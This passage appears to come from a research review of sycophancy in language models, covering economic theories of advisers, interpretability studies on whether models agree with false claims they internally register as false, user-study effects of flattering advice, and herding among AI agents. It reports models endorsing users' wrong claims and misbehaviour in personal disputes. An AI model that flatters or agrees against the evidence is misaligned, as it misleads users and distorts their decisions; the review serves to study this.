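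Even a clear result would not show what happens in training, where the score has real consequences. A second experiment could test this by training copies of one model, each with a different share of its user ratings replaced by grades from an answer key. If the theory describes the training process, the copies graded more often against the key should end up less sycophantic, even in conversations where nobody mentions a score.

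There is some reason to expect training to have an effect. Denison and others (2024), cited by Ye and colleagues, found that models trained to seek users' approval in simple conversations could go on to pursue rewards more strategically.

### The user, or anyone with an opinion?

A worker in the yes-man model tries to match the supervisor's opinion because his pay depends on the match. A colleague's opinion matters to him only as a clue to the truth or to what the supervisor thinks. If sycophancy works the same way, language models should follow the user much more than they follow an equally reliable bystander.

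Shapira and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting the most plausible wrong answer. An unsupported claim moved the models somewhat more when it came from the user than from a friend or stranger. But claims from professors, textbooks and other apparently credible sources moved them far more. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Most models moved nearly as much when the user reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer as when the tool itself returned it.

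Following a good source can be rational even when the source turns out to be wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model assigns 80% probability to its own answer and divides the rest equally among the other nine. This makes its answer 36 times as likely as any other. A source then picks one of the other nine. If the source is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, Bayes' rule makes the source's option 2.25 times as likely as the model's, so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the model's answer is still four times as likely as the source's, so the model should keep it.

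Deference to users and deference to reliable sources seem to rely on similar parts of the network. In two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they used new examples of sycophancy. The mechanisms therefore overlap only partly, so part of the deference to users may have a separate cause.

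*BASIL* estimates the size of that user-specific part. It first states that a named but otherwise unknown person expects an outcome, then replaces that person with the user. The figures below are average changes in log odds. The second column shows the extra shift when the opinion becomes the user's.

| Model | A stranger states the opinion | Extra shift when the user states it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | −0.04 | 1.16 |
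| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion weights | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Assuming natural logarithms, an extra shift of 1.16 would raise a probability of 50% to 76%, whereas 0.07 would raise it only to 52%. Every model gave the user extra weight, but the two commercial models gave only a little. This extra weight need not be sycophancy, because someone who asks about a negotiation may know more about it than a random stranger. Wang and colleagues held the claimed expertise constant and still found that "I believe" increased agreement by an average of 13.6% compared with "they believe".

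The user's role as an audience apparently explains little of this extra weight, since hiding the answer from the user made little difference. Shapira and colleagues also checked that the models could use information about who would see the answer. In a control task, one option earned points only if the user received the response, and the models' choices reflected this.

But their private grader had no opinion. An experiment closer to the theory would involve telling the model that the user believes one wrong answer and the person who will rate the response believes another. An adviser with career concerns would side with the rater, while an honest adviser would treat the two alike if they were equally knowledgeable. This experiment would also separate the user from the evaluator, whom most sycophancy tests treat as the same person.

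### Does the model still know better?

The worker in the yes-man example believed the truth was about 9 but reported 5. The simplest way to discover such a private belief is to ask for it when the evaluator can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues did roughly this with their private grader, and found little sign that the models had a different, unreported opinion.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a private belief in a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In a 32-layer version of Llama 3.1, a preference for the correct answer normally emerged around layers 16 to 19. When the user had stated a wrong answer, a strong preference for the correct one never formed. The model therefore did not seem to reach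 the correct answer and then suppress it.

In another experiment, copying activations from a prompt without an opinion into one with an opinion reduced sycophancy. This doesn't prove where sycophancy begins, because the activations came from Llama's last layer, where the answer is almost complete.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion after testing 12 open models. It studied attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. The heads that responded most strongly to false statements presented alone overlapped by 40–87%, depending on the model, with those that responded most strongly when a user stated a false belief. Switching off the shared heads in a small Gemma model raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging facts hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Llama 3.3 was about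 a tenth as sycophantic as Llama 3.1 but still had the shared heads.

These results show that the models contain information about the user's mistake and that this information helps them avoid agreeing with it. They are weaker evidence that a model still has this information when it does agree with the mistake, because Pandey's main comparison averages over prompts with correct and incorrect opinions, whether or not the model agreed with them.

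In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) directly compared models' agreement with true claims and their agreement with false ones (sycophantic agreement), using facts and sums the models had been shown to know. For each behaviour they calculated a direction, which is the average difference between the activations when the behaviour was present and when it was absent. In one Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement to the activations made the model accept more false claims but had little effect on its agreement with true ones.

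This result is hard to explain if the model has simply come to believe the user, because the two kinds of agreement should then look alike inside the network. But without the added direction, the model almost never accepted false claims on these easy questions. The experiment therefore shows that the model can represent the difference between the two kinds of agreement, but not that it represents the user's claim as false on harder questions where users actually change its answer.

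The studies may also be compatible, because Wang and colleagues looked for a preferred answer, while Pandey looked for a signal that a claim is false. A network could carry that signal about a user's claim without ever favouring the correct alternative.

Whether this counts as a private belief depends on what the model does with the information. A researcher may be able to read the truth of a claim from the activations even if the model doesn't use that information. Switching off components can show that the model does use it, at least for the behaviour in question. A person's belief has wider effects, shaping what they say, how they plan and what they bet on. Pandey therefore uses "lying" for a pattern in the network, without claiming that the model intends to deceive.

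Asking a model for its confidence does not settle whether it privately believes something different from what it tells the user. *BASIL* treats stated probabilities as commitments in the model's visible output and does not claim that they match an inner state. *Pander Score* adds that they need not match the confidence the same model expresses in ordinary replies. A more demanding test would let a model agree with a user's false claim, then give it a separate task that it can complete only by using the correct fact. If the model completed the task while still endorsing the false claim to the user, the case for a private belief would be much stronger.

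### How sycophantic are current models?

The answer varies widely by model and by test. In the test by Celebi and colleagues, the share of answers that matched the expert's false claim ranged from 94% for a small Qwen model to 4% for GPT-5. It was 80% for GPT-4, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for GPT-4.1.

Even these low figures overstate the false claim's influence. GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong option on 47 of 1,302 questions, but it had chosen the same option on 35 of those without any expert. It switched to the expert's option on only the other 12, or about 0.9% of all questions. The corresponding figure is 7.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71% for GPT-4.

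Not all of the newer models that Shapira and colleagues tested continued this improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's claim far more often than Claude Opus 5 did, although the claim was correct in half of the cases. The tests used different questions and kinds of pressure, so their scores cannot be compared directly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had made changes to reduce sycophancy. The expert test supports this for factual questions, but Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic in personal advice on the ELEPHANT benchmark.

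*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that none of the studies it reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. The one study that used human evaluators had them rate the model's general performance. The paper identifies five common ways of measuring sycophancy, such as giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?" or having another model judge the answers. Some of these tests also cannot distinguish sycophancy from legitimate personalisation or from a general susceptibility to misleading text. The paper recommends more neutral terms, such as "response alignment", when no human judgement is involved.

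This objection is only partly convincing for factual questions. Researchers can compare a model's shift with the evidence without asking whether the answer sounds servile, and a user may not notice that an agreeable answer is wrong. But the objection is important for tests of career concerns, because those tests depend on what the evaluator approves of. Counting how often a model agrees does not show whether people would have preferred it to disagree. More recent research has begun to study people's perceptions. Rehani and others (2026), cited by Ye and colleagues, found that people distinguish between uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and do not dislike them equally.

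### Approval, character or habit?

Of the three explanations for why models agree, a fixed goal of winning approval fits the evidence on factual questions worst. A model with that goal should give the most weight to the person whose approval it seeks, and should behave differently when that person cannot see its answer. But models often follow sources that cannot give approval, and they follow the user about as much when the user cannot see the answer. Approval seeking may still play some part, because models give extra weight to users and there are signs that some models detect the mistakes they go along with.

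The evidence is mixed on whether the user's words lead the model to play a character who shares the user's outlook. This could explain why Wang and colleagues found that the correct answer never becomes the preferred one inside the network. But such a character should side with the user over a professor mentioned in passing, and the models usually sided with the professor.

Habit is the best fit, but the habit is not simply to apologise and change the answer whenever someone objects. Models shift less when they answer consistently, and their shift also depends on how reliable the source appears. A more plausible habit is to use whatever claims appear in the prompt, giving more weight to those that look authoritative and too much to a user's bare assertion. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar explanation. Such a habit would also make the effect of word order less surprising, since a habit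 need not be consistent in the way a rational strategy would be.

Such a habit could begin when a model learns to predict text, then strengthen or weaken as raters reward its answers. In that case, the economic models could help explain the training pressures, even if a finished model has no career to protect.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about facts. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise had a direction in the activations almost unrelated to that of either kind of agreement, and that they could increase praise separately. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the mechanism behind factual deference also produces inflated feedback or emotional validation. So a desire for approval could still explain why a model flatters a user's poem, even if it does not explain why the model accepts the user's arithmetic.

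## Do users see through the agreement and discount it?

The damage from sycophancy depends on how users interpret the answer, whatever makes the model agree. In the economic models, evaluators know the adviser's incentives and correct for them, as employers in Holmstrom's model subtract the effort they expect from output. Biased reports then convey less information but don't mislead evaluators on average. AI users seem to correct for sycophancy much less. A sycophantic model's advice can still improve their decisions, because it includes points they had not considered.

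### What discounting requires

Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and tells a chatbot that she leans towards believing it. Half of the chatbot's replies agree with her automatically. The other half are honest and are right 80% of the time. So the chatbot agrees with her 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false.

| Reply | How often she gets it | Her belief if she trusts every reply | Her belief if she discounts correctly |
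|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| Disagrees | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | | 65% | 50% |

Such claims are true half the time, so a user who discounts agreement is right on average, while a user who trusts it is 15 points too confident. Discounting doesn't recover the lost information, since agreement now raises her confidence by only 10 points. Disagreement still changes her confidence by the full amount because the assistant never disagrees automatically.

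To discount correctly, the user has to know how often the chatbot agrees automatically. If she thought it did so in one reply out of ten, its agreement would leave her about 75% confident in her view, which is still much too high. A boss may learn a subordinate's habits by checking advice against results for years, but a chatbot's user often doesn't find out whether the advice was right. In Meloso and colleagues' experiment with coloured balls, evaluators drew the wrong conclusions from the reports even though they saw the truth every round.

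### How a rational user can go wrong

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. She starts at 50% on a question with two possible answers and talks to a bot for up to 100 rounds. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability she currently gives it. The bot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. It replies sycophantically with probability π, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it replies impartially, reporting one of the two facts at random.

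In the basic version, the user believes every reply is impartial. Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favor of the answer it supports. If she hears twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one, she becomes more than 99% confident in the false answer, which the researchers call a catastrophic delusional spiral. This almost never happens with an impartial bot, but it happens in about half of conversations when every reply is sycophantic, because the bot amplifies whichever opinion she happens to state first. The rate rises significantly even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic (π = 10%).

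Restricting the bot to true facts reduces these spirals but does not eliminate the effect of sycophancy. When the user states the false answer, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time, and a sycophantic bot will report that fact. An impartial bot would report a supporting fact only 40% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user. She knows how reliable the facts are, that the bot mixes impartial and sycophantic replies, and exactly how it chooses its sycophantic replies. She does not know π or which replies are sycophantic. She first treats every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then revises her estimate of π along with her opinion on the question.

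This user spirals far less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial bot when π is between 10% and 50%. At higher values, she soon notices that the bot keeps agreeing with her and stops relying on it. Bots that report only true facts are harder for her to detect, and they significantly raise the rate of spiraling whenever π is 20% or higher.

The result is compatible with the economists' claim that a rational evaluator is not fooled on average. Under Bayes' rule, the informed user can become 99% confident in the false answer in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the values of π she considered possible. This limit does not apply to the user who thinks the bot is impartial. The large effects in the paper therefore come from a mistaken belief about the bot, although a small increase in risk would still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

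People can also make bad decisions even when their beliefs are correct on average. Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model of persuasion, in which a prosecutor influences a judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor can choose investigations that make all the guilty defendants and an equal number of innocent ones look exactly 50% likely to be guilty. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent, although her beliefs are correct on average.

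### Confidence without progress

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a user who does not know that the chatbot chooses its examples to fit her hypothesis. Suppose two rules are equally likely, and the first produces round numbers 80% of the time and the second 20%. Users state whichever rule they favour, and the chatbot generates an example as if that rule were true. After seeing the example, those who stated the first rule will give it an average probability of 68%, and those who stated the second will give the first 32%. Each group has become more confident in its own rule, but the average probability given to the first rule across all users is still 50%, whichever rule is true. If the example had been drawn from the true rule, both groups would have given that rule an average of 68%.

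In general, if p(h) is the user's probability for hypothesis h before the example d, the average of her later probability is

Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) p(h) ÷ p(d)] = p(h), summed over all possible examples d.

The p(d) outside the brackets is how often the chatbot produces each example, averaged over the hypotheses users state. The p(d) inside the brackets comes from Bayes' rule. The two cancel because users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs and the chatbot generates examples to match those hypotheses. An individual who keeps receiving examples of the same hypothesis will still become almost certain of it.

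Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the model chose these sequences.

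| How the model chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth condition, the model had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The ordinary model thus had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm hypotheses. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, and feel vindicated. Participants who saw random sequences lost confidence, which was mostly justified because about 70% of them still had the wrong rule.

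The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant, so the comparison with random sequences is more convincing. But 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group, which makes the size of the fall in confidence less certain. The researchers also did not tell participants how the model chose its sequences. The experiment therefore shows that people fail to discover this kind of bias by themselves, but not whether they would allow for it if they knew about it.

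### Agreement in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about people's own behaviour. They first gave 11 leading models several sets of questions, and the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

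Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they did. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model for eight turns. The agreeable model in this live chat made participants rate themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends by 10%. The written replies in the other two experiments had larger effects.

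Users rated the agreeable model's answers as higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. If they had discounted its agreement, they should have trusted it less as a source of advice. Some called it "objective" or "honest". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

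A warning should help if users don't know that models tend to agree. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict with an agreeable model. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the model might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the model by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, but did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect.

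The researchers' evidence for a gap between what users think of a model and how much it influences them is weaker than it looks. The warning changed trust only slightly, and the margin of error allows for a similarly small fall in how right people felt they were. The warning also didn't specify how often the model agrees too much, only that it *may*, so even a perfect Bayesian would not have known how much to discount its agreement.

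Users who recognise flattery may still not discount it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites experiments in which people thought better of a computer that flattered them, even when they knew the flattery was insincere. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who correctly explain that raters reward agreement during training. Some users who notice sycophancy use the model only for practical tasks, but one wrote that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it".

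### Advice that moved people away from their leanings

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that talking to an agreeable model usually made people's decisions less extreme. About 1,500 participants each made ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or what a company would earn. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without advice, after a short chat with a model set up to resemble ordinary ChatGPT, or after a chat with a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

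The ordinary version was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, from about 1.03 without advice. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the reduction was statistically significant in only ten. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% predicted that sycophantic advice would push people further apart.

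The likely explanation is that the other 38% of the considerations were more often new to the participant. Suppose someone hears six arguments for her leaning and four against it, but had already thought of five of the supporting arguments and one of the opposing ones. She has learned one new argument for her leaning and three against it, so she may reasonably change her mind even if she believes everything the model says. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary version also reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

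Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users may have learned to discount agreeable language, as employers discount excellent grades when every applicant has them. Frequent AI users moved further from their initial leanings than other participants, which fits this idea. But participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a major concern responded no differently from the rest, although they should have been the most likely to discount agreeable language.

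The more sycophantic version provides stronger evidence against full discounting. It raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and the gap barely narrowed. This alone proves little, because a user who discounted perfectly would also learn less from advice with fewer counterarguments. But participants became more certain of their decisions than with the ordinary version, even though the advice appeared to improve their accuracy less. Users who fully allowed for the bias should not have gained more confidence from worse advice.

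### Why the experiments point different ways

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the user behaved badly in a dispute | Mostly decisions about money, forecasts and policy |
| Comparison | A model that disapproved of the user's behaviour | No advice, and a more agreeable model |
| Outcome | How right people felt and whether they would make amends | Final decisions, most with money at stake |
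| Users' verdict on more agreement | Better and more trustworthy | Slightly less useful and enjoyable |

The choice of comparison explains much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their result combines the effects of hearing "you were right" and hearing "you were wrong". They had no group without advice, so they cannot show whether an agreeable model leaves people surer of themselves than they would have been alone. They considered a neutral model but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separates the two effects better by comparing agreeable models with neutral ones and, in two of its studies, with models that challenge the user.

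Both experiments found that more agreement moves people towards their own view. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version left opposing groups about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary version did, but not significantly further apart than no advice did.

How much information the advice contains probably matters too. Sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which people in a dispute tend to neglect. The ordinary model in the decision experiment regularly raised opposing considerations.

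The effect of the subject is harder to judge. People may care more about believing they treated a friend well than about believing a sales forecast. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but deciding how much to give a stranger is less personal than judging one's own past behaviour. An experiment could settle this by having people discuss real disputes with an ordinary model, with a more agreeable one, or not at all.

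### When users do not discount

Discounting normally limits what an adviser can gain by agreeing. In reputational cheap talk, the adviser gains nothing by conforming once the evaluator understands the incentive and ignores the report. If users never learn to discount agreement, the gain remains, and a developer that trains on their ratings or competes for their business faces stronger pressure towards agreement than the model's equilibrium implies. Besides losing information, users also end up with beliefs that are wrong on average, as the trusting user did in the first example.

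Preference training could push a model to agree with users even if they discounted its agreement. Like a yes-man's wage, the reward does not depend on whether the listener believes what is said. A user who doubts a flattering answer may still give it a thumbs-up because she enjoyed it.

Users do not seem to reward ever more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again after talking to the more sycophantic version, although this difference was only marginally significant. Their comparison of 54 other models also found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, both trust and satisfaction ratings were lower when the model put accuracy first, but not clearly higher when it was extra sycophantic. Together with Cheng and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that approval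 rises as a model moves from criticism to ordinary agreeableness and then levels off. If so, user ratings would discourage developers from making models much less agreeable than they are now, but would not necessarily lead them to make models more agreeable.

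## Do AI agents copy one another, and for the reasons the theory gives?

AI agents often copy one another, but none of the experiments described here shows that they do so to appear competent. This matters because language models increasingly work in groups, where one model's answer becomes part of another's prompt. In some experiments agents follow earlier choices more than people do, and in others they ignore choices they could benefit from following. Copies of one model also tend to agree without seeing each other's answers, because they share training.

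### Recommending songs

In 2006 Salganik, Dodds and Watts published Music Lab, an experiment in which people sampled 48 songs by unknown bands and downloaded the ones they liked. When participants could see earlier download counts, popular songs became even more popular, and different songs became hits in different groups. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026).

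They used 48 newly generated songs, so that no model could have met them in training, and presented each as a title and lyrics without sound. Every agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model the researchers ran 17 separate worlds:

- one independent world, in which 1,440 agents saw nothing of each other's choices;
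- eight worlds of weak influence, in which 720 agents acted in turn and saw how many recommendations each song had so far;
- eight worlds of strong influence, also with 720 agents each, in which the list was sorted by that number as well.

This comes to 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. The independent world shows what a model's agents recommend when left alone. To measure how far an influence world departs from that, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

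D = Σ p(i) log[p(i) ÷ q(i)], summed over all songs i,

where p(i) is a song's share of recommendations in the influence world and q(i) its share in the independent one. Averaged over the models, the divergence was about nine times the figure for Music Lab's human participants under weak influence and about four times under strong influence.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in behaviour, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in shares. Suppose two songs are equally popular in the independent world, and influence moves their shares to 64% and 36% in one population and to 90% and 10% in another. The shift in the second population is less than three times as large, but the divergence is about nine times as large.

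Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, copied less. The eight non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also diverged less, but this is only a correlation across 13 models that differ in many ways.

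The table compares two predictors of a song's success: its popularity in the independent world and its popularity among the first 30 agents or people in the same influence world. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Population | Weak influence: independent popularity | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent popularity | Strong influence: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
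| Humans | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The human crowd also corrected itself. In 15 of Music Lab's 16 influence worlds, the second half of the downloads matched independent taste better than the first half. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the language models, it rose or fell depending on the model and the world, and the average change under strong influence was about zero. Reasoning models copied less but did not reliably correct themselves either. They might have done so with more than 720 agents.

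Hashemi and colleagues describe the human figures as a qualitative benchmark because the two experiments differ in several ways. People listened to music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded them, whereas agents read lyrics, tried exactly four songs and recommended them. Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid and agents saw them in a list. People also strongly preferred songs near the top of a list whatever their popularity, and most models did not. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a response to position, which may hide part of the gap between people and agents. Only a new experiment that gives people the agents' exact task could settle the comparison.

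The agents copied one another even though the prompt mentioned nobody who would judge their taste, so they had no motive for reputational herding. The remaining explanations are statistical herding and a habit of going along with whatever number appears beside an option. Statistical herding is plausible at the first step, where an agent has only a title to go on and a high count is real information about which lyrics other agents liked. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. But taste has no verifiable answer, so nobody can calculate how much weight the counts deserved, and the experiment doesn't establish why the agents copied.

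### Private signals and a right answer

A laboratory version of the informational cascade allows that calculation. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private signal and the decisions of one to three advisers, and told them how accurate each source was. In the medical task, a patient was equally likely to have appendicitis or diverticulitis. The model's private signal was a symptom that pointed to the right disease two-thirds of the time, and each adviser was right just as often. The signals were weaker in a legal task (55%) and slightly stronger in an investment task (70%).

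The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule prescribes. The table converts these weights into the accuracy the models in effect attributed to each source.

| Task | True accuracy of every source | Own signal treated as | Each adviser treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 67% | 65% |

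When the evidence favoured one answer, the models chose it at least 85% of the time, so they were using the information. In the legal task, they gave advisers almost twice as much weight as their own equally good signal. When the two sources cancelled out, the models followed their own signal in 40% of legal cases, 54% of medical cases and 61% of investment cases.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* interprets the legal result as a shift towards conforming for approval when evidence is weak. The data don't establish this. The legal task was the only one with signals of 55%, so its wording, rather than the weak evidence, may have caused the difference. The effect is also small, since treating a 55% adviser as a 58% one rarely changes a decision. And the models gave human and AI advisers the same weight, although an agent that wanted approval would have more reason to please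 humans. Part of the pattern may be insensitivity to the stated accuracy, since the models treated advisers with accuracies from 55% to 70% as if they ranged from 58% to 65%. This cannot explain why the models underweighted their own signal in the legal task.

The advisers in that experiment followed a script and had judged independently. Results have been more mixed where agents respond to each other's real choices. *Bias Cascade* (2026) includes a task in which eight agents receive private signals and act over eight rounds. Showing them the history of earlier actions had the predicted effect in 47.5% of comparisons and the opposite effect in 32.5%. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) suggests one reason why such experiments can fail. It had models replay a study in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product that comes with a delivery delay. Some know the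 product's quality, and the others should realise that a long wait may mean that informed people have bought it. No model reproduced all of the human results. In some cases the informed agents often failed to choose rationally, so the others could infer little about quality from the wait.

### Traders who ignored the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a study at the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) found less herding among language models than among people. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino in which 32 financial professionals traded a single asset. The asset starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and decides to buy, sell or do nothing. A computerised market maker updates the price after every trade. Hansen and Lee gave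 the same instructions to four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

In the simplest version, a trader should always follow her own signal rather than copy the others, because the price already reflects what she could learn from them. Suppose the first trader buys. The market maker infers a good signal and raises the price to 70. If the second trader has a bad signal, the two signals cancel, the asset is worth 50 to her, and she should sell. If she has a good signal, it is worth about 84 and she should buy.

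In a second version, there is only a 15% chance that an event has changed the asset's value. Traders who receive a signal know that the event has happened, but the market maker does not and treats most trades as noise. The price therefore lags behind the evidence from past trades, and a trader can profit by following the others even when her own signal contradicts them.

| | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
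| Price reflects earlier trades: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Price reflects earlier trades: herded | 5% | 0% |
| Price lags behind: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Price lags behind: herded | 6% | 0% |
| Price lags behind: herding would have paid | 40% | 37% |

Hansen and Lee (2026) presented these figures separately for each model in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, and the models differed widely. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 37%. But no model herded in either version.

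Following one's own signal is often a mistake when the price lags behind the information in earlier trades, although Hansen and Lee call it "rational". In one round, the earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and done nothing once, and the price was 62. Using only its own signal, Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would sell after a bad one. Counting the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so selling at 62 gave up an expected 21. The models seemed independent only because they failed to treat other traders' actions as evidence.

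With extra guidance on how to maximise profit, the models did herd, in 47% of their decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 per round. Offering payment had no such effect. The models followed their own signal at least 95% of the time, whether the prompt offered nothing for profit or a million pounds per unit. The colour of the signals had a much larger effect than payment, although it would make no difference to an agent that weighed evidence consistently. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%, and in a quarter of cases the models bought on bad news and sold on good.

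The song and trading studies thus give opposite results. Statistical herding theory predicts copying in the second trading game, where copying is profitable, but the models did not copy. This may be because the two studies present information differently. Each song appears with its recommendation count, so an agent can simply choose the highest, whereas it has to draw inferences from a list of trades. That explanation would be more consistent with agents reacting to visible cues than with agents working out what others must have known. However, the two studies used different models, and those in the trading game were older.

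Markets can also be unstable when AI traders herd less. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that model-driven traders, like many human investors, expect recent price movements to continue. That can inflate a bubble even if no trader watches the others. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that different models behave very differently, and suggests that earlier simulations may have produced more reassuring results because their agents varied too little.

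### Giving way to a majority

In 1951 Solomon Asch asked people to make an easy judgment after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer. The people he tested went along with the group in about 32% of trials. Researchers have adapted the experiment for language models by listing other participants' answers in the prompt. For example, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed models seven identical wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and studied how conformity varied with the identity of the supposed participants.

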